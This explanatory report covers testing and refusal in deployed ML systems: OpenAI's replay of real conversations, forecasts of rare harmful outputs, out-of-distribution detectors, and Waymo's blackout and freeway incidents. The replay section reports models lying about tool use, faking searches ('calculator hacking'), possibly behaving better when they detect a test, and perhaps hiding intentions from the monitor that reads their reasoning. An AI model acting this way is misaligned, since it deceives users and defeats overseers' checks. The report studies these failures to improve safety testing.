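A new camera in a hospital could have the same effect as pixelation. The team trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, again varying only the random starting values, and tested them on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies' AUCs varied more on this camera than on the standard test set. Two of the copies gave about equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras, but their reliability differed markedly for the new one. A hospital that had tested one of these copies with its old cameras could not tell from the results how well that copy would work with the new camera.

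More tests on expected use do not show how a model will behave outside it. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, argue that held-out accuracy cannot identify the model that will work best elsewhere unless the developer makes further assumptions. In one of their examples, the training photographs show cars in cities and birds in nature. A classifier can label them correctly by recognising either the object or the background, and the developer needs a photograph that separates the two, such as one of a bird in a street, to find out which it uses.

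Some researchers train several models together and penalise them for relying on the same features. If all the models still fit the data, the developer knows that the data are compatible with several ways of doing the task. Choosing between those ways still requires expert knowledge or test cases from outside the training distribution.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI has developed a test that takes its inputs from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations that people had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and the other nine include inventing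 facts and lying about tool use. The share of replies with each problem is the forecast for the new model. After release, the team runs the same checks on real conversations to see whether the forecast was right.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. Software first removed information that could identify the users. The paper reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

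Tests built from real conversations are also harder for a model to recognise, and a model that recognises a test could behave better than usual. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, but at least 98.9% of the examples in each group of conventional tests. A developer can also use new conversations to test each release, whereas a fixed test becomes much less useful once a model has trained on near-copies of it.

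For comparison, the team used OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave. Over three launches, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. For instance, help with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 cases per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.1, but rose on the difficult prompts. Prompts selected because they made one model misbehave may poorly predict how often the next model fails in ordinary use.

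The two methods are closer than the result of 12 against 7 makes them look. Three of the six errors with the difficult prompts concerned extremist content. The prompts on that topic had drawn no failures from any of the models, so they predicted neither a rise nor a fall. If smaller changes are also counted, replaying conversations was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

A much cruder forecast also did well. For GPT-5.4, the team assumed that every problem would remain as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. Replaying conversations was more accurate than this forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better on average. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying was more accurate in 8. But a forecast of no change will inevitably do badly on categories selected because they changed, and nobody knows before release which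 those will be.

The table shows four of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. After the release, but before looking at the results, the team revised them using an improved method. It made the forecasts for the earlier models retrospectively.

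### Why one forecast was 21 times too low

The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. A developer relying on the forecast would have expected the rate to fall to about a sixth of its previous level, but it tripled.

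To find the cause, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and conversations matched real use, any difference in the results had to come from the test setup or chance. The setup explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect setup, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main fault was that the software generating the replies differed from the real product's, and says it has since fixed this. A test with realistic inputs can therefore still mislead if the system around the model is unrealistic.

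Changes in what users asked caused smaller errors, but this result comes from successive versions of similar models. Williams and colleagues warn that it does not show how well the method would work if a model's abilities suddenly expanded. A new tool or a world event could also change people's conversations in ways that old ones would not reflect, though the team thinks using the most recent conversations would help. Each test covers only one new reply, so it cannot show how users would have responded to the new model earlier in the conversation. However, preliminary tests with several replies did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

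The researchers repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. This is surprisingly good, but Sheahan and Carroll found much larger errors for six kinds of misbehaviour that they associate with tools and longer tasks. On average, these errors were about 37 times as large as those for the other kinds, though a few extreme errors could dominate such an average. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages.

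### What the replayed conversations leave out

The team also ran an automated audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 to look for kinds of misbehaviour that were not on its list, and found none. According to the researchers, this makes it unlikely that any new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred at a rate above about 1 in 35,000.

For a sample of this size, the 3/n formula would give a bound of 0.0004%. The team's threshold is about seven times higher because the team assumes that the audit needs ten examples to detect a new kind of misbehaviour, and allows for up to ten new kinds at once. A kind that occurs at a rate of 1 in 35,000 would appear in the sample 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times only 0.5% of the time. With ten such kinds, the chance that at least one appears fewer than ten times is at most 5%.

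This calculation assumes that the audit always catches a problem with ten examples in the sample. Little evidence supports this. The audit did find calculator hacking when the team replayed conversations with GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. But this was only one behaviour, and a fairly common one, and the team already knew about it when they ran the check.

The threshold also covers only part of OpenAI's traffic. The main study excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise users, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It also excluded the coding agent Codex and all software that calls the models through OpenAI's API. A company that has a model read attached contracts therefore cannot apply the 0.003% figure to its own use, even if its employees ask ordinary questions.

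Coding agents need a different setup because they act on files and websites. If an unreleased model worked on live systems during a test, it could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the team had another language model imitate the tools' responses. The team gave this model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of earlier tool responses and read-only access to online services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, it did so 11.6% of the time.

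OpenAI says its experiments cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed ones. The company therefore still uses adversarial prompts and other stress tests to look for very rare but severe failures. It could also replay risky conversations more often and weight the results to correct for this. But neither larger samples nor weights would reveal a failure that only a new tool makes possible if none of the old conversations would lead the model to use that tool harmfully.

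Finally, the forecasts depend on how well the checking model recognises misbehaviour. It often relies on the tested model's written reasoning to detect deception. Williams and colleagues expect this method to become less reliable if future models leave important steps out of their reasoning or learn to hide their intentions.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Recording only whether each reply was a failure leaves out how likely each query is to produce one. A model may answer one query harmfully once in 1,000 attempts and another once in a billion. It will usually pass a single test on either query, but the first is much more dangerous. Jones and colleagues use such differences in probability to forecast failures in deployments larger than their test.

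For each query, they estimate the elicitation probability p, the chance that a random answer shows the behaviour they are looking for. They then convert it into a score

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. Drawing on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, they assume that for high scores

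log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the riskiest query among n, they look for the score that only one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a,

and converting this score back into a probability gives

p(n) = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

As a result, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities above one in a million and the top 0.1% above one in 10,000. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it falls by a third again with each tenfold increase, it reaches about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should then have an elicitation probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60. If the team had sampled only one answer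 per query in the original test, the model would probably not have given any harmful answers.

The team tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, the team forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. In most of these tests, the behaviour was writing one particular harmful sentence, because the team could compute the probability of that with a single calculation.

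The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts from larger samples were more accurate, with 86% of those from 900 queries to 90,000 falling within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one. This is an important advantage because underestimates could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

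In a more realistic but smaller experiment, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that useful instructions would contain. The forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. They were right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

A deployment can also be risky without any especially dangerous query, because small chances of failure add up over many queries. The team used its fitted line to forecast the chance of at least one failure when each query receives one answer. Forecasts made from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

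All these forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. This was true by design in the experiments, because the same model wrote both sets from the same instructions. Real users find new uses for a model, and attackers change their approach when one fails. Even without such changes, the method can miss a rare kind of query that is unlike the others. Suppose one query in a million uses an obscure code that always gets a harmful answer. A sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain no such query, so the ten highest scores would not reveal that it exists.

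The experiments also covered only deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to much larger ones, but checking this would require millions or billions of queries.

Developers can search for failures directly instead of waiting for them to appear in a sample. The team notes that a search may find failures too rare to occur in real use, and may miss others because it targets the wrong kind of input.

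### False alarms or hidden failures?

Tools for testing neural networks typically take an image that the network classifies correctly and alter it until the classification changes. Software-testing researchers disagree about what to do with the strange inputs this search finds. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, argue that many of them are not worth testing.

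A generative model trained on the same images as the classifier estimated how likely each new image was under the training distribution. An image counted as invalid if this estimate was below a threshold. For handwritten digits, the threshold was the value that best separated digits from pictures of clothing. On average, 42% of the images from three testing tools were invalid, and one tool produced only invalid images.

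Invalid images take up time, because someone has to check whether each apparent failure matters. They can also make a test seem more thorough than it is. Some testers measure the share of a network's units that their images activate, much as programmers measure how much of a program their tests run. In one example, adding invalid images raised this share from 69% to 81%. Dola and colleagues therefore changed one of the tools to look for images that were both likely and misclassified. With the same starting images, the modified tool found 5.6 times as many valid failures on handwritten digits as the original.

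Whether an image counts as valid can depend on the generative model used to judge it. For one tool's altered digits, the original model rejected fewer than half of the images for every classifier, while a different generative model rejected all of them. A low score means only that an image is unlike the training data. If those data cover a narrower range of inputs than deployment does, discarding low-scoring images removes the tests that could reveal the gap.

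In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) count an image as valid if someone who knows the subject can recognise it and confidently label it. They had 220 people judge images from five testing tools, two people per image, and compared these judgments with the results of two automatic checks, including the one from Dola and colleagues.

On images where both people agreed, the automatic checks matched their judgement 78% of the time. Riccio and Tonella call this a good match, but a check that accepted every image would have matched about 88% of the time, because people recognised most of the images.

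The check from Dola and colleagues did especially badly on altered digits from a tool called DeepXplore. People agreed that 75 of the images were recognisable and 18 were not. The check rejected 65 of the 75 and accepted all 18. Every digit in the training data has a black background, but DeepXplore often made parts of the background grey. Most of the rejected images were genuine failures, because the classifier misread digits that people could read. Such failures would matter in a product that reads digits from smudged paper.

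False alarms also got through the automatic checks. For photographs of house numbers, the checks accepted every image from a tool called Sinvad, and people recognised a digit in 90% of the images on which they agreed. But people saw the digit that the tool had started with in only 9% of the recognised images. In the others, the tool may have recorded a correct answer as an error. Checking how realistic an image looks does not prevent this problem, but Stutz and colleagues avoided it by training a separate generative model for each class.

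*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that monitors power equipment and alters photographs to test its fault detector for the weather in new places. For example, it adds Canadian snow to a picture from South Korea. Some of the altered pictures were useless. In one, the snow was so dense that an expert could not have found a fault, and another had snowflakes where they made no sense.

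Ghobari and colleagues worry that such images produce errors that would never occur in real use and take up testing time that could have revealed real ones. Their method compares each altered image with its original using 13 measures, and a person judges the uncertain cases. The method was right 97% of the time on average, clearly more often than two methods that each relied on a single measure, one of them based on a generative model. A snowy picture can pass this check even if the detector's training data contain no snow, so the check is more useful than one against the training data for a developer who expects deployment to differ from that data.

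A strange input is a false alarm if it has no correct answer or the tool has recorded the wrong one. If people can tell what the answer should be, the failure is real, though it may be too rare to matter unless someone can cause it deliberately. A real snowstorm that completely hides the equipment is a harder case because the picture does not show whether there is a fault. A camera in Canada might well take such a picture, and a classifier without an input check would still return an answer. Dola and colleagues suggest putting a check in front of the network that returns an error for unfamiliar inputs. Testers could then limit the network's tests to expected inputs, but they would have to test the check on a much wider range.

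## Detecting and refusing inputs outside the training data

The input check that Dola and colleagues suggest is an alternative to broader training. The developer keeps the restricted training data and tries to stop the system from acting on inputs that differ too much from it.

### A score and a threshold

A detector gives each input x a score s(x), which should be higher for less familiar inputs. The system answers if the score is below a threshold and otherwise abstains. Abstaining may mean returning an error, stopping a machine or passing the input on, as the Gemini cascade did.

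A developer can set the threshold using ordinary inputs alone, for example so that 95% of them score below it. The system will then needlessly refuse the other 5%. The share of unfamiliar inputs that it misses depends on the detector, and measuring that share requires some unfamiliar inputs.

Let a be the share of ordinary inputs that the system refuses and m the share of unfamiliar inputs that it accepts. With e, r_in and r_out as before, the failure rate among the inputs it answers is

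[(1 − e)(1 − a) r_in + e m r_out] / [(1 − e)(1 − a) + e m].

In the earlier invented example, the restricted model failed on 1 in 10,000 inputs inside its chosen support and on 20% of inputs outside it. Inputs outside the support made up 1 in 1,000 of all inputs. The table shows the effect of adding detectors that refuse 5% of ordinary inputs.

| Unfamiliar inputs missed | Ordinary inputs refused, per million inputs | Unfamiliar inputs refused, per million inputs | Failures per million answers |
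|---|---|---|---|
| All (no detector) | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| 90% | 49,950 | 100 | 289 |
| 60% | 49,950 | 400 | 226 |
| 10% | 49,950 | 900 | 121 |

Broad training gave 250 failures per million inputs without refusing any. The restricted model fails less often than that if its detector misses fewer than about 71% of unfamiliar inputs, but someone then has to handle 50,000 refusals per million inputs. At a miss rate of 60%, the system refuses about 125 ordinary inputs for every unfamiliar one it catches.

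The calculation assumes that the model would fail as often on the unfamiliar inputs the detector catches as on those it misses. If the detector mostly catches inputs the model would have handled correctly, it prevents fewer failures than the table suggests.

### Why a model's confidence is a poor detector

The easiest score to compute is the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its most likely label. The system refuses an input if this probability is too low. But a classifier has to divide all its probability among the labels it knows. Suppose a network trained on cats and dogs has learned that pointed shapes indicate cats. An aeroplane's wings might then produce raw scores of 5 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", which softmax converts into 99.3% confidence that the aeroplane is a cat.

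Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such errors are inherent in the method. Low confidence means the model cannot choose between known labels, which is different from the input coming from another distribution. They tested 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, with thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary images. On average, confidence-based scores missed over 60% of unfamiliar images.

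Results on text were worse. A language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another was right 96.3% of the time on familiar data. Confidence scores missed more than 95% of the examples from one unfamiliar dataset, SNLI, and more than 92% from another. A random score would have missed 95%. But SNLI poses the same task with different sentences, so the model may have answered many of the missed examples correctly.

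Confidence can also be low for familiar inputs. Some ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is reasonable. Confidence scores distinguished these photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUC of about 0.6, little better than chance.

Another kind of detector uses a network's internal features, which are the numbers it calculates before choosing a label. The detector measures how far an input's features are from those of the training data. This fails if the network never learned features that distinguish the input from the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had not needed to tell cats from dogs in training, and a distance score detected the dogs with an AUC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

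Larger models learn more features, but this improves detection only slowly. A classifier trained on the features of both ordinary and unfamiliar images shows the best result any such detector could achieve. Even with a very large model trained on internet-scale data, this classifier's AUC was more than 5 points below perfect on the hardest comparison. Practical detectors did worse because they had no unfamiliar examples to show which features mattered. The features that best revealed one unfamiliar dataset worsened detection of others.

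Adding an "anything else" label to the classifier again requires outside data. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice. In another test, they trained a network to give uncertain predictions on a varied set of outside images. This improved detection of most new kinds of object, but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar objects, which the network should have been able to label.

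A detector that uses a generative model to estimate the probability of each input, like Dola and colleagues' check, has a different weakness. It can get worse when its model of the ordinary data improves. In Li and colleagues' example, ordinary values have a mean of 0 and unfamiliar ones a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An accurate model of the ordinary values rates −2 and 2 as equally probable, and its AUC is 0.86. An inaccurate model centered far below 0 rates higher values as less probable, and its AUC is 0.92.

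*ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten methods of predicting a classifier's performance on shifted data, using 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. The methods worked on some shifts, such as artificial corruption of images, but not across the range of complex real ones. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that deliberate attacks and shifts produced by generative models were among the hardest cases for detectors added to an already trained classifier.

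Even when a detector correctly flags an input, the developer may not know how the classifier should respond. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that a single score can fail to distinguish a blurred picture of a familiar object from a clear picture of a butterfly, which the classifier has no label for. It may be right to classify the blurred picture anyway.

### A learner that may refuse single inputs

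*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) presents a learning algorithm that can guarantee few errors on arbitrary inputs if it may refuse some of them. The algorithm needs unlabelled deployment inputs before it decides which to refuse.

Let P be the training distribution, Q the deployment distribution and f the correct rule. The learner produces a classifier h and a set S of inputs that it will answer. It aims to keep two quantities small:

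- the chance that an input from Q is in S and h gets it wrong;
- the chance that an input from P is outside S.

The second quantity counts only refusals of ordinary inputs, because no learner can be guaranteed to answer most of Q. If every deployment input is unlike the training data, refusing them all may be the only safe choice.

The Rejectron algorithm first trains a rule, h, on the labelled examples. It then searches for another rule that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it on many deployment inputs, and refuses the inputs where the two disagree. It repeats the search on the remaining inputs until it finds no rule that disagrees with h on enough of them.

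Suppose a chemical process works only between two unknown temperatures. In the training data, it works at 20 and 30 degrees and fails at 10 and 40. Every temperature range that fits these examples includes everything from 20 to 30 degrees, but the possible ranges differ between 10 and 20 and between 30 and 40. If many deployment inputs fall in those gaps, Rejectron refuses them.

This limits errors because the correct rule is one of the candidates. If h still made many errors on the deployment inputs it accepted, the correct rule would agree with h on the training data but disagree on many of those inputs, so the search would have continued.

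Rejectron needs the deployment inputs because an attacker who finds one misclassified image can send it thousands of times. A detector that examines each image separately may not flag it, whereas Rejectron can detect the cluster of copies.

With n labelled training examples and n unlabelled deployment inputs, the guarantee uses the quantity

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the candidate rules can label in every possible way, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on Q is at most 2ε* and the refusal rate on P is at most ε*.

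For linear classifiers with nine input features, d is 10. With a million examples of each kind and δ = 5%, the guarantee limits errors to 6.8% of deployment inputs and refusals to 3.4% of ordinary ones. Lowering the error bound to 1 in 10,000 would take roughly 900 billion examples of each kind. Actual results may be much better than these bounds, but the theorem gives little assurance about rare failures.

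The slow improvement is partly unavoidable. When training and deployment match, the error bound shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that when deployment inputs can be arbitrary, no method can guarantee a bound better than √(d/n) on some problems, even with unlimited unlabelled data from deployment.

The guarantee also assumes that the correct answer to each input stays the same (no concept shift) and that one of the candidate rules is perfect. If the best rule has an error rate of η on both distributions, errors plus refusals can be on the order of √η or more. For example, if the best rule errs once in 10,000 inputs, errors and refusals could total about one in 100, up to a constant factor.

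Refusals can mostly affect people unlike those in the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using their method where this would cause harm. For face classifiers trained mainly on light-skinned people, for example, they recommend collecting more varied data or not using machine learning at all.

### A learner that may refuse a whole deployment

Deciding whether to refuse each input separately can take an impractical amount of computation. Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the candidate rule with the fewest errors, and for many kinds of rule nobody knows a fast way to do that. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) sets an easier task. Its learner also receives labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs, but it either rejects the whole deployment or supplies a classifier for all of it.

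The learning algorithm must meet two conditions, each with high probability. If it accepts, its classifier's error rate in deployment must be at most a chosen ε. If the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it must accept. It may reject after a harmless shift, so a hospital whose patients differ slightly from those in the training data could be denied a model that would have worked well there.

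One method calculates the mean of each input feature, and of products of up to k features, in the deployment data. If any of these means differs too much from its value in the training distribution, the learner rejects the deployment data. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training data. Because the means are close, two such polynomials that nearly agree in training also nearly agree in deployment.

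The fast algorithms assume that the training inputs follow a simple known distribution, such as a normal distribution or independent coin flips, which hospital records and stories do not. The algorithms also cover only certain types of rule, including linear classifiers and small decision trees. For some other types, the test takes far more computation than learning the rule. With 100 input features, and ignoring constants and the required accuracy, known methods can learn certain rules in about 2¹⁰ steps, while any learner that meets the two conditions needs about 2¹⁰⁰.

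The deployment inputs have no labels, so the learner can't detect a change in the correct answers. To allow for this, Klivans and colleagues add to the error bound a term proportional to λ, the lowest total of training error and deployment error that any single candidate rule can achieve. They prove that some such term is unavoidable. If two hospitals treat identical patients differently, λ may be large, and the learner may still accept the inputs.

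With ε at 1%, the learner can also accept a deployment where 0.1% of inputs are unfamiliar and its classifier fails on all of them.

### The approved conditions for a self-driving car

Both theories treat a refusal as an answer the system withholds. A self-driving car that refuses to continue is still on the road.

The 2024 version of the California Code of Regulations defines a car's operational design domain as the conditions in which its makers designed the automated system to work properly. These include the area, type of road, speed, weather and time of day. The code also defines a "minimal risk condition", a low-risk state that the car enters automatically if its driving system fails, in practice often by stopping.

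State regulators approve each company's domain. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, adopted by California's Department of Motor Vehicles in 2026, requires a manufacturer to certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside the domain. Before getting its first permit for ordinary cars, the manufacturer must also test them for at least 50,000 miles throughout that domain, but this testing may well not include a citywide emergency.

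A self-driving car can enforce some of its operating limits with a map, but others require it to detect conditions such as heavy rain. It can enforce those limits only as reliably as it detects the conditions.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis there were already able to handle a dark traffic light by treating the junction as a four-way stop. A single broken light was therefore an expected case, but a large number of dark lights at once strained the system.

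When a Waymo car was unsure about a dark traffic light, it could ask a remote worker to confirm that it should proceed, and it waited for a reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment. The checks had worked in smaller power outages.

In a filing to state regulators, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above usual and replies slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

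The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. They also made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that regulators define as ones where the car cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these, the car later drove on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve the remaining vehicles. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as congestion, so the figures do not give a failure rate per dark junction.

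Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for its entire fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. If each request took 30 seconds, an invented figure, they could answer 140 a minute. At 100 requests a minute, there would be almost no wait. If the cars were uncertain more often and requests rose to 170 a minute, the queue would grow by 30 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request would wait more than two minutes.

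CBS News also reported that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo did not mention this in its filing and attributed the delays to the backlog of requests.

### Was stopping safe?

A stationary car is less likely to hit someone, but it can block people who need to get past. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, lists several such cases. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Firefighters at a substation had to move a third Waymo before more crews could arrive.

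The city identified 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven blocked public transport, including one that delayed a vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold.

Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. Suspending the service did not immediately clear the streets, because the cars still had to park or drive back through the same congestion.

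These records can't show how much of the disruption the cars caused, since the power cut also disrupted traffic and increased emergency calls. The city thinks the records undercount the problem because its staff were busy with the emergency. At a January hearing, covered in Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), a Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles, but even a small number matters if one of them delays an ambulance by 40 minutes.

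Stopping was therefore reasonable for one uncertain car, but unsafe for many cars at once in the middle of junctions. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that such vehicles generally stop and ask for help when unsure. He saw the incident as a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the system treats each car independently.

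The disruption a refusal causes also depends on where it happens. A car that pulls over to the kerb interrupts only its own journey, but if it waits in a junction it also blocks other traffic. A detector that simply triggers a stop does not account for the car's location.

Waymo's remedies use information from the whole fleet. A sudden rise in cars' questions about dark traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark an area as having a power cut so that cars there need less confirmation. Like Rejectron, this approach uses unusual inputs that are more informative together than one at a time. But fewer confirmation checks give people fewer chances to catch a mistake.

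The city asked regulators to require emergency plans that scale with a company's fleet size. The problem persisted the following summer, when Waymo cars were involved in gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

### Driving on when a car should stop

Waymo's cars have also made the opposite mistake. In June 2026, the company recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed, according to the US road safety regulator NHTSA. All of Waymo's driverless cars had new software by 29 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*.

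The incidents continued. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and that another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. On 11 November 2026, the Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from all California freeways until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) adds that Waymo also suspended its freeway service in other states.

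Waymo had taken a similar step in April, after finding that its cars might slow down but not stop for standing water on faster roads. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* describes an interim remedy that narrowed the cars' approved scope to exclude more conditions with a high risk of flooding.

If cars are banned from freeways, they can use a map to tell where not to drive, instead of having to recognise the edge of a construction zone. This makes the refusal much more reliable, but it also keeps the cars off stretches of freeway they could have driven safely.
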